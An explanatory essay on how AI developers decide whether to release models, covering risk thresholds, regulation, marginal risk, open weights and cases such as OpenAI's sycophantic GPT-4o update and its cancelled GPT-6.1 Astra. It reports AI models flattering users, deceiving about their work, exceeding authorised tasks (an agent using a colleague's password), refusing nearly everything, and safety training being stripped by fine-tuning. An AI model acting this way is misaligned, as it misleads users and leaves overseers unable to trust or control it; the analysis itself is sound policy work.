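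Sexual images of children are a different kind of exception because criminal law sets the limit. US federal law prohibits producing or possessing such material, including computer-generated images that look like a real child. OpenAI scans for it and reports upload attempts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A draft guide to misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, covers these images and intimate images made without consent alongside biological weapons, but leaves out hallucination and bias. The EU's new ban on nudification tools is a similar hard rule. Zero tolerance can mean that a single confirmed example in testing blocks the launch, however rare the prompt, but it can't require proof that a model will never produce such an image, because no finite test could provide it.

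### Standards from outside the companies

NIST's guidance for generative AI is broader than the companies' frameworks. Its profile AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), covers 12 risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination), hateful content, harmful bias, and people's emotional entanglement with AI systems. NIST defines risk by both the probability of a harm and the size of its consequences, so a common moderate harm can count as much as a rare severe one.

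NIST then suggests that organisations set "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them in a go/no-go decision on deployment, as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps such standards to security controls. It also suggests planning how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and tells organisations to consider untruthful and offensive output and psychological effects when they rank risks. This advice comes closer than the company frameworks to a general release rule for harmful outputs, but each organisation has to choose its own thresholds, so a company could follow it and still allow one dangerous medical answer in ten.

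*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, also doesn't specify what should stop a release. It sorts models by capability and type of release, then gives a baseline and sometimes a higher recommended standard for each combination. The baseline includes an ethics review process that defines "when a model should not be released". The guidance also recommends that developers test for harmful outputs in foreseeable but unintended uses and adjust their plans based on the results. It is useful mainly as a checklist for companies that have no process of their own.

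The EU's rules have more legal force. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to reduce the risk, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

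These rules can block a release, although each company writes its own tiers. In OpenAI's version, a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level "is not deployed" unless further safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. But the code names only four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation), so a signatory can satisfy it on all four and still release a chatbot that invents references.

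| Document | Is it binding? | On whom, and since when |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | No | Any organisation may use it; published in July 2024 |
| Partnership on AI guidance | No | Any developer may use it |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act; published in July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | Yes | Developers of the largest models, since August 2, 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026 |
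| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | Large developers of frontier models, since January 1, 2026 |

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it sets no limit on risk. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which gives outsiders something to enforce but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A rule such as "we will sufficiently minimise the risk" is much harder to break than "we will not release above 0.1%".

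### How a developer could set a number

A developer could also write a numerical limit for ordinary harms. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week in which somebody mentions suicide. The developer first defines a failure, such as a reply that encourages suicide or describes a method, and then decides how many failures it would accept. If it would accept 100 a week, the limit is one in 10,000 of these conversations, or 0.01%. Accepting any failures is unpleasant, but a developer that releases the chatbot without a limit is still accepting some, without knowing how many.

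Next, the developer decides how much testing is enough to show that the model meets the limit. If it tests 60,000 realistic conversations and finds one failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.008%, and the model passes. A second failure would raise the bound to about 0.0105%, and the model would not pass. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass less than 2% of the time.

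However, a model with a failure rate one-fifth of the limit would still produce two or more failures in this test about a third of the time, and the developer would block it needlessly. With 300,000 conversations, the developer could allow up to 20 failures and keep the same assurance. The safer model would then produce about six failures on average and almost never be blocked, which would avoid needless delays. People would have to confirm each flagged reply, because an automatic grader's false alarms would far outnumber such rare failures.

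A relative limit makes more sense for sets of hard cases, because failure rates on them don't reflect everyday rates. The developer could block any model that fails significantly more often than its predecessor on the same prompts. Either way, the rule should name the person who can grant an exception and require that person to publish the reason.

The main argument for a numerical limit is that staff can agree on it calmly months before a launch. Once the company has announced a date and bought the advertising, almost any result can look tolerable. Companies do face this pressure. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. If the limit is already in writing, anyone who wants to launch a model that fails to meet it has to ask openly for an exception.

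Critics of numerical limits raise two good objections. Developers can game a test by training on similar prompts, narrowing the definition of failure or choosing a lenient grader. Tests also miss problems nobody thought to measure, which is how the sycophantic GPT-4o update came to be released. These are good reasons not to treat a pass as permission to launch, but much weaker reasons to launch after a fail. Gaming a test makes a model look better than it is, so a model that fails anyway probably has a real problem. A limit also has no effect if the company rewrites it whenever a model gets close, so it needs a fixed period during which changes apply only to later models.

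### Who should have the power to block

Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The companies have moved some way towards this view. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

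Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. An earlier bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was more cautious. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

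Their complaint about strength has merit. Before a release, the government would have test results and forecasts, and it is hard to prove from those that a catastrophe is imminent. But with a lower bar, an administration could hold up a chatbot because it disliked the answers. Requiring a judge's approval makes that less likely, so lawmakers could keep that requirement and drop the word "imminent".

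Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that big companies can afford resident evaluators and long assessments that their smaller competitors can't. Limiting the duties to the largest models, as the EU and California do, would address much of this concern, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous product.

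The European Commission already has part of this power. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary, and to fine a developer that refuses. The proposals in the United States are aimed at catastrophes. Under Anthropic's bill, a chatbot that gave dangerous drug doses would not count as an imminent catastrophe, so its developer alone would still decide whether to release it.

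## How should harm be weighed against a model's value?

A developer needs a rule for cases where a new model is better in one way and worse in another. Suppose the developer tests two models on ten million health questions typical of real use and gets these results.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful answers | 1,000 (0.01%) | 1,500 (0.015%) |
| Needless refusals | 400,000 (4%) | 100,000 (1%) |

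The new model would give 500 more answers that could seriously injure somebody, and it would stop refusing legitimate questions from 300,000 people. Developers could apply any of five rules here, and the rules lead to different decisions about whether to release the model.

| Rule | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition of seriously harmful answers | Block it, and withdraw the old one too |
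| A maximum rate of 0.02% | Release |
| No regression from the previous model | Block |
| Marginal risk over existing tools | Depends on which tools |
| Expected benefit minus expected harm | Release only if one harmful answer counts for less than 600 needless refusals |

### Prohibiting an output absolutely

Some outputs have so little legitimate value that there is almost nothing to weigh against the harm. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) see no benefit that could justify "intolerable" risks. An absolute rule against such outputs protects people who get nothing from the model. A woman shown in a faked nude, for example, isn't compensated by the millions of useful pictures the model makes for others. A team under deadline pressure can argue that a rate of 0.03% is close enough to a limit of 0.02%, but it can't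 argue that three harmful outputs are close enough to none, so an absolute rule is also hard to weaken.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, holds that "any amount of Holocaust denial or minimization is problematic" in a model's output. For ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers gave 17 open-weight models ten prompts, ten times each. When asked for compelling arguments that the Holocaust didn't happen, the models produced harmful content in 14% of responses, or roughly two dozen of 170. ADL concedes that 14% may seem low but insists that developers should eliminate such content. The models did worse when asked for information about untraceable "ghost guns" and silencers (68%) and for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops (44%).

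ADL's scores warrant some caution. The researchers scanned responses for typical refusal phrases, evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only", and harmful keywords, then combined the three rates into a "guardrail score". The keywords included "racist", so an answer explaining why a claim is racist could count as harmful. People also reviewed responses, but ADL accepts that some may be misclassified. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100 and Google's Gemma-3 scored 57. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99, largely because it refused nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of its results.

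ADL also tested two closed models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 94 and produced no harmful content, while the newer GPT-5 scored 75 and produced harmful content in 26% of responses. ADL suggests this may be because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where GPT-4o would refuse. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from the scoring. A developer that blocked every release with a flagged keyword would end up with a model like gpt-oss-20b.

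ADL is right about the goal, and the rule can work if the prohibited output is defined narrowly enough. A model that never argues sincerely that the Holocaust didn't happen loses nothing of value, but it would be less useful if it couldn't explain deniers' arguments to a teacher who wants to rebut them. As with sexual images of children, the rule can only mean that one confirmed example in testing blocks the launch until the developer fixes the cause.

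An absolute rule against dangerous errors doesn't suit health answers. Any model that answers ten million health questions will get some of them dangerously wrong, so the rule would force the developer to withdraw both models and leave everyone without an answer.

### Setting a maximum rate

Other dangerous industries accept some risk but limit its size. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

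A maximum rate has the advantage of depending on the harm people face. A limit of 0.02% stays the same regardless of how good the last model was or what a competitor has released.

The closest equivalent for chatbots is MLCommons's limit of 0.1% bad responses for its top grade. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that the limit was stricter than any current system could meet, and that the grades should help nontechnical people decide whether to release a system. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies the same limit to models under attack. But the AILuminate benchmark doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice, so a top grade would provide no evidence about the health example. Its automatic grader also tends to flag harmless responses, which could prevent a safe model from getting the top grade.

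In the health example, 0.02% of ten million is 2,000 harmful answers, so both models pass. The rule's main weakness is that once two models are under the limit, the developer can replace the safer one with the more dangerous one without needing a reason.

British safety regulators deal with this by also requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The European Commission's draft AI Act would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) preferred ALARP because it lets developers consider costs and benefits. A developer following ALARP couldn't accept 500 more harmful answers if a modest change to the new model would prevent them.

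### Requiring no regression

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a practical case for a similar comparison in AI. An organisation replacing a process with an AI system would ideally measure both against the true outcomes, but those are often unknown, late or expensive to collect, so it is easier to compare the two systems with each other.

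A moral argument also supports the rule. A company that replaces a model people rely on with a more dangerous one makes some of them worse off without their consent.

The new health model fails because 1,500 harmful answers is more than 1,000. A model with 1,001 harmful answers and no needless refusals would also fail, which is hard to defend. The rule also blocks good models by chance if a developer applies it to many harms separately. If two models are equally safe and the developer compares them in 12 independent categories, with a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the new one will appear worse in at least one category 46% of the time.

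GAMAB compares risk "globally", meaning in total, so a new system may cause more of one kind of accident if it prevents more of another. Needless refusals can also lead to injuries, for instance when someone with chest pain gets no useful answer and goes to bed. Suppose every seriously harmful answer leads to one injury. If more than one in 600 of the 300,000 people the new model no longer refuses would otherwise have been seriously harmed, it prevents more than 500 injuries and is the safer model overall.

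### Comparing the model with existing tools

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a six-step framework for assessing deliberate misuse of open-weight models. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could handle the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete.

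They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for security flaws low, because attackers already had tools, nobody had shown that open models had helped them, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the risk from faked intimate images considerable, because people could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and nobody could recall the copies.

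Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about security flaws is out of date, since models in 2026 are far better at finding them. But they stated their assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically, so readers can easily see why the conclusion needs another look.

The best argument for the rule is that withholding a model prevents only harm that wouldn't have happened without the model. ADL's prompt about synagogues illustrates this. Anyone can find synagogue addresses on an online map, so a model that lists them adds little to what an attacker can do, however disturbing the answer is.

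Most critics object to the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline lets risk climb without any single release looking alarming. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the risk after ten releases can reach 2.6 times the original. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and consider it bad policy, particularly for open weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both kinds of baseline, comparing models with the tools of 2021 in its definition of dangerous help and with rivals' models in its clause on lowering safeguards.

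Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. They consider marginal risk sensible in general but distrust measuring it against competitors' models, because a company can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how good its safeguards are. Accidental harms such as bad health advice also grow with the number of users, so a second careless chatbot injures people whom the first would not have reached. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that one laboratory's carelessness does not excuse another for risking a pandemic.

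These objections seem decisive for accidental harm but are weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal needs only one tool and may already have it.

In the health example, whether the new model reduces harm depends on the baseline. If people without a chatbot would rely on web searches that seriously mislead 2,000 of them, the new model prevents 500 harmful answers compared with having no chatbot, but adds 500 compared with the old model. The old model is the right baseline here because the developer can keep offering it.

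### Weighing expected benefit against expected harm

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it has no way to trade benefits against risks and ignores the cost of not releasing. A calculation of expected benefit minus expected harm includes both. For the health example it is:

net value = (300,000 × cost of a needless refusal) − (500 × cost of a harmful answer)

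The result is positive only if one harmful answer does less harm than 600 refusals combined. The argument for this rule is that it counts refusals as losses, which a prohibition or a maximum rate leaves out.

Whether 600 refusals is a lot depends on how much harm each one does. If each makes somebody spend five minutes searching elsewhere, 600 refusals waste 50 hours. Few people would accept a serious injury to one person to save strangers 50 hours, so on that assumption the developer should block the model. But some refusals do much more harm than that, and some harmful answers do none because nobody acts on them. If only one in ten users follows the harmful advice, the extra 500 answers cause 50 injuries. The new model then prevents more injuries than it causes if more than one in 6,000 of the people it stops refusing would have been seriously harmed by a refusal.

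A trial could estimate these proportions, so the developer doesn't have to settle them by arguing about values. Such evidence is still patchy. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted some wrong medical answers despite hedges, so a developer can't count on users to catch the 500. For dangerous capabilities, Raman and colleagues recommend "human-uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies date from 2024 or before, and developers have long since replaced the models tested.

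Benefit and harm can also come from the same ability. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was also the first model to carry out a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish. These results can't be weighed directly against each other, because the number of flaws fixed doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and a simulated break-in doesn't measure how much harm real ones would do.

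### What the sums leave out

The total number of harmful answers can hide who bears the harm. Suppose 5% of the ten million health questions come from people with kidney disease, and they receive 600 of the new model's 1,500 harmful answers because the model doesn't account for how the disease affects doses. Their rate of harmful answers is 0.12%, six times the limit, even though the model's overall rate is within it. The people who benefit from fewer refusals may mostly be healthy. A developer can catch this by applying the limit separately to each group it has reason to consider vulnerable.

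Consent also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has at least chosen to use it, although few users know how often it is wrong. A person whom the model defames or depicts naked in a fake image didn't choose to be involved and gets no benefit. Developers can reasonably let users take some risk for their own benefit, but they should be much stricter about risks to outsiders.

Expected values are also unreliable for rare catastrophes. Take a model worth $10 million in benefits that might contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $100,000 if the chance of disaster is one in a million, which makes the model well worth releasing, but $1 billion if the chance is one in a hundred. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, in which case the calculation can't settle whether to release the model. *Open Problems in Frontier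 AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It mentions an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably in most of them. When a catastrophe is possible, this method usually favours the option that can be reversed.

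Weighing harm against value also depends on what people would use instead if the developer withheld the model. Those seeking a dangerous capability may only have to wait for an open-weight model that has it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's estimate that recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Withholding a closed model may therefore only postpone a threat, although a few months can be valuable if somebody uses them to prepare.

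Finally, the company that estimates a model's value earns money if the estimate is high. It can bias the health calculation in its favor without lying, for example by counting every vague answer from the old model as a needless refusal. Williams and colleagues note that because Meta's framework takes benefits into account, the company may be inclined to release models with weaker safeguards, and other companies could weaken theirs in response. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. For the health model, a panel of patients and doctors could choose the exchange rate before anyone had seen the results. The developer would still run the test but couldn't choose the rate to get the result it wanted.

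### Whether a limited release changes the answer

So far the developer has had to choose either the old model or the new one for everybody. It may do better by using each model where it is stronger. Suppose 500,000 of the questions concern drug doses, and the two models handle them like this.

| Dose questions only | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful answers | 200 | 800 |
| Needless refusals | 60,000 | 15,000 |

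If the developer sends dose questions to the old model and everything else to the new one, users get a total of 900 harmful answers and 145,000 needless refusals. Both figures are lower than the old model's, so the combination passes every rule except absolute prohibition. The developer no longer has to trade one harm for the other, so the hard moral question about 600 refusals does not arise. Not every fault will be confined to one subject, but a developer should check whether a fault is confined in this way before concluding that it faces a trade-off.

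A developer can also restrict who gets the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to look for flaws in their own software. Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical model of when such a head start is worth the delay. In it, a laboratory first decides how long to keep a new AI model from attackers. An attacker and a defender then race over a security flaw. The attacker must find it and write working attack code, while the defender must find it, write a patch, test it, publish it and wait for users to install it. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has.

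The average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Applying this to the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, gives these average times for a single flaw. The times don't account for attackers who work backwards from a published patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack code ready | Patch published |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
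| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone at once speeds up both attackers and defenders but leaves defenders further behind, while giving it to defenders first puts them ahead. In the full simulation with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

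The exact number of weeks deserves little weight. The success rates came from a panel of five security experts simulated by GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues assumed that attackers don't get the model early. They also assumed, rather than measured, how much is lost by delaying release, and a larger loss shortens the best head start. Whatever the exact figures, a delay helps if somebody can use it to remove the danger.

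That condition also explains the limits of releasing the smallest version of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A few months without misuse of a small model are weak evidence that a larger one is safe, because the small model may lack the ability that would make the larger one worth misusing. Advance warning would also do little to prevent harm from wrong drug doses, since hospitals have no patch to install before the full release. A limited release of the health model is useful mainly for learning how it behaves.

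### Learning from users without experimenting on them

Real use reveals things that tests miss, but a limited release will usually reveal a model's benefits long before its harms. The developer needs about 420 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in needless refusals from 4% to 1%, but about 780,000 per model to have the same chance of detecting the rise in harmful answers from 0.01% to 0.015%. A small trial would therefore almost certainly make the new model look like a clear improvement. OpenAI's small live test of the GPT-4o update it later withdrew was similarly misleading, since users liked the answers.

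A trial large enough to detect the harm would also cause some of it. In answering 780,000 questions, the new model would give about 39 additional seriously harmful answers compared with the old one. People in a drug trial agree to take part, but most chatbot users don't know which version they are talking to.

The developer can learn much of this without exposing users to the new model's answers by running it in the background, showing users only the old model's answers, and having graders compare the two. The comparison shows how often the new model would have given harmful answers, but not whether people would have acted on them or what people do after a refusal. Those questions justify a live trial if users know they are in one and can leave, and if the developer has decided in advance how many harmful answers will end it. Starting with doctors and nurses would reduce the danger because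 they are more likely to notice a wrong dose, but the results would be less informative about patients, who ask different questions and catch fewer errors.

### Why open weights need a stricter test

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't route dose questions to another model, restrict access to defenders or end a trial, so a mistake does more harm. Suppose the new health model handles ten million questions a week, and a fault causes 500 extra harmful answers each week. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the fault after two weeks, the fault will have caused 1,000 harmful answers. If the weights are public and copies with the fault go on answering half as many questions for two years, it will cause 26,000. The fault would have to be 26 times rarer in the open version to do no more damage than in the hosted one.

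Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model should judge the most harmful version a skilled person could make of it, not just the version released. Most users can't remove safety training themselves, but one capable team can do it and post the result for everyone. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed some of the best methods by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. A high safe completion rate is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe unless the developer has first tried to remove the model's safeguards.

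Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. Raman and colleagues want a margin of safety for open-weight models, for example by setting the limit on a dangerous capability halfway to a human expert's level.

Developers can give open weights a safeguard that stays with every copy by removing hazardous material from the training data. Moonshot did this before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The filtering made K3.1 Pro safer, but the model was still far more capable of attack than the one people could already download, so a no-regression rule would have blocked its release.

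The filtering may not last, either. Tse and colleagues describe strong evidence for filtering in the first stage of training, because nobody can reactivate an ability a model never learned. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the model shares a base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If that is right, Moonshot probably filtered too late to remove what the base model already knew. Maier also points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it had released the weights, which it could not take back. Even thorough filtering wouldn't help much with harmful medical answers, which usually come from errors and gaps in a model's knowledge rather than from knowledge it shouldn't have.

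Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 more cautiously, as Tse and colleagues describe. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order delayed publishing the weights, which cannot be undone, until the developer knew most about the model.

A stricter test can still allow developers to publish weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the AI Security Institute's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But permanence can also protect users. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own machines can keep using the same version for as long as they like. A clinic that had tested and trusted the old health model could keep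 using it, whatever the developer decided about the new one.

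## How have developers decided when the evidence conflicted?

Comparing harm and benefit depends on evidence that often conflicts before a release. OpenAI had to decide on conflicting evidence three times in nineteen months. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that users liked but some of its testers had doubts about, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less honest about its work and more likely to exceed its instructions. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although tests showed that this model was also less honest about its work.

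### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI prepares an update like this by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that carries details from one conversation into later ones. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

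A simple example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.2 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, training favours honesty when:

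0.2 × (1 − *w*) > 0.5 × *w*

With *w* at 0.2, training favours honesty by 0.16 to 0.10. If another change halves the primary signal's preference for honesty, from 0.2 to 0.1, training still favours honesty without the thumbs signal. With both changes, training favours flattery by 0.10 to 0.08, a problem that a developer would have missed by testing each change separately.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects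 a user's attitudes back, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model could pass even if it harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed, because users would probably have approved of either a better model or a more flattering one. The testers' unease was vague, but they knew how the model was supposed to behave.

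OpenAI's choice still had some justification, because experienced testers will often dislike something about a new model, and a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while staff wrote a few hundred conversations in which a model would be likely to flatter the user, then compared the old and new models on them. Users already had a working GPT-4o, so the delay would have done them little harm.

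The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, which quickly reduced the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

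On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would now explain even minor updates and their known limitations.

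The promise leaves OpenAI some discretion. One passage says that behavioural faults "should be launch blocking", but another commits the company only to "formally consider" them as blocking concerns. If a new model were much more deceptive than its predecessor, the first wording would block its release, while the second would let OpenAI release it after considering the problem.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

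On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray adds that Jain described what the company considered high levels of deception and said the model would go beyond its original task without asking for further directions.

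News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or only postponed it. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, said the model "likely faces delays". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported a cancellation, citing the *New York Times*. CBS News' headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, suggests a postponement, but the article's summary says OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model.

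Later events support the view that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra rather than postponing it. In October, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, and there was also a GPT-6.1 Sol. But the next Astra model available to customers was GPT-6.2, so OpenAI skipped the 6.1 release of its most powerful line. Some of the confusion may come from August, when the company did postpone an Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra but would eventually release it, which it did in September.

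The faults Jain described are closely related to an ability OpenAI wanted to improve. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human assistance. An agent working alone for hours has to be persistent, trying another method when one fails instead of giving up or asking for help every few minutes. But some obstacles are deliberate. If an agent is compiling a staffing report and can't access the payroll folder, a persistent one might use a colleague's saved password. A more restrained agent would stop and ask, which is safer but may delay the user by an afternoon if permission was only a formality.

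This trade-off can make overreach look like progress. Suppose 10 tasks in a test of 100 can be finished only by exceeding the user's permission. A model that respects the limits can finish at most 90, while one that ignores them can finish all 100. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would record the ten violations as a ten-point improvement. A developer has to count those ten tasks as failures to tell whether the new model is more useful.

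An agent's overreach is more dangerous when false reporting hides it. A user who reads "I used Priya's saved password to open the payroll folder" can object, change the password and stop the agent from doing it again. If the agent writes only that the report is finished, the user has no reason to check what it did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor in early September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra had behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had sold to customers a few months earlier. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have done worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than Sol, which would mean that OpenAI had raised its standard over the summer. If it was worse than both, the decision was much easier.

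### How experts reacted to the cancellation

Researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found the debate strange, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail.

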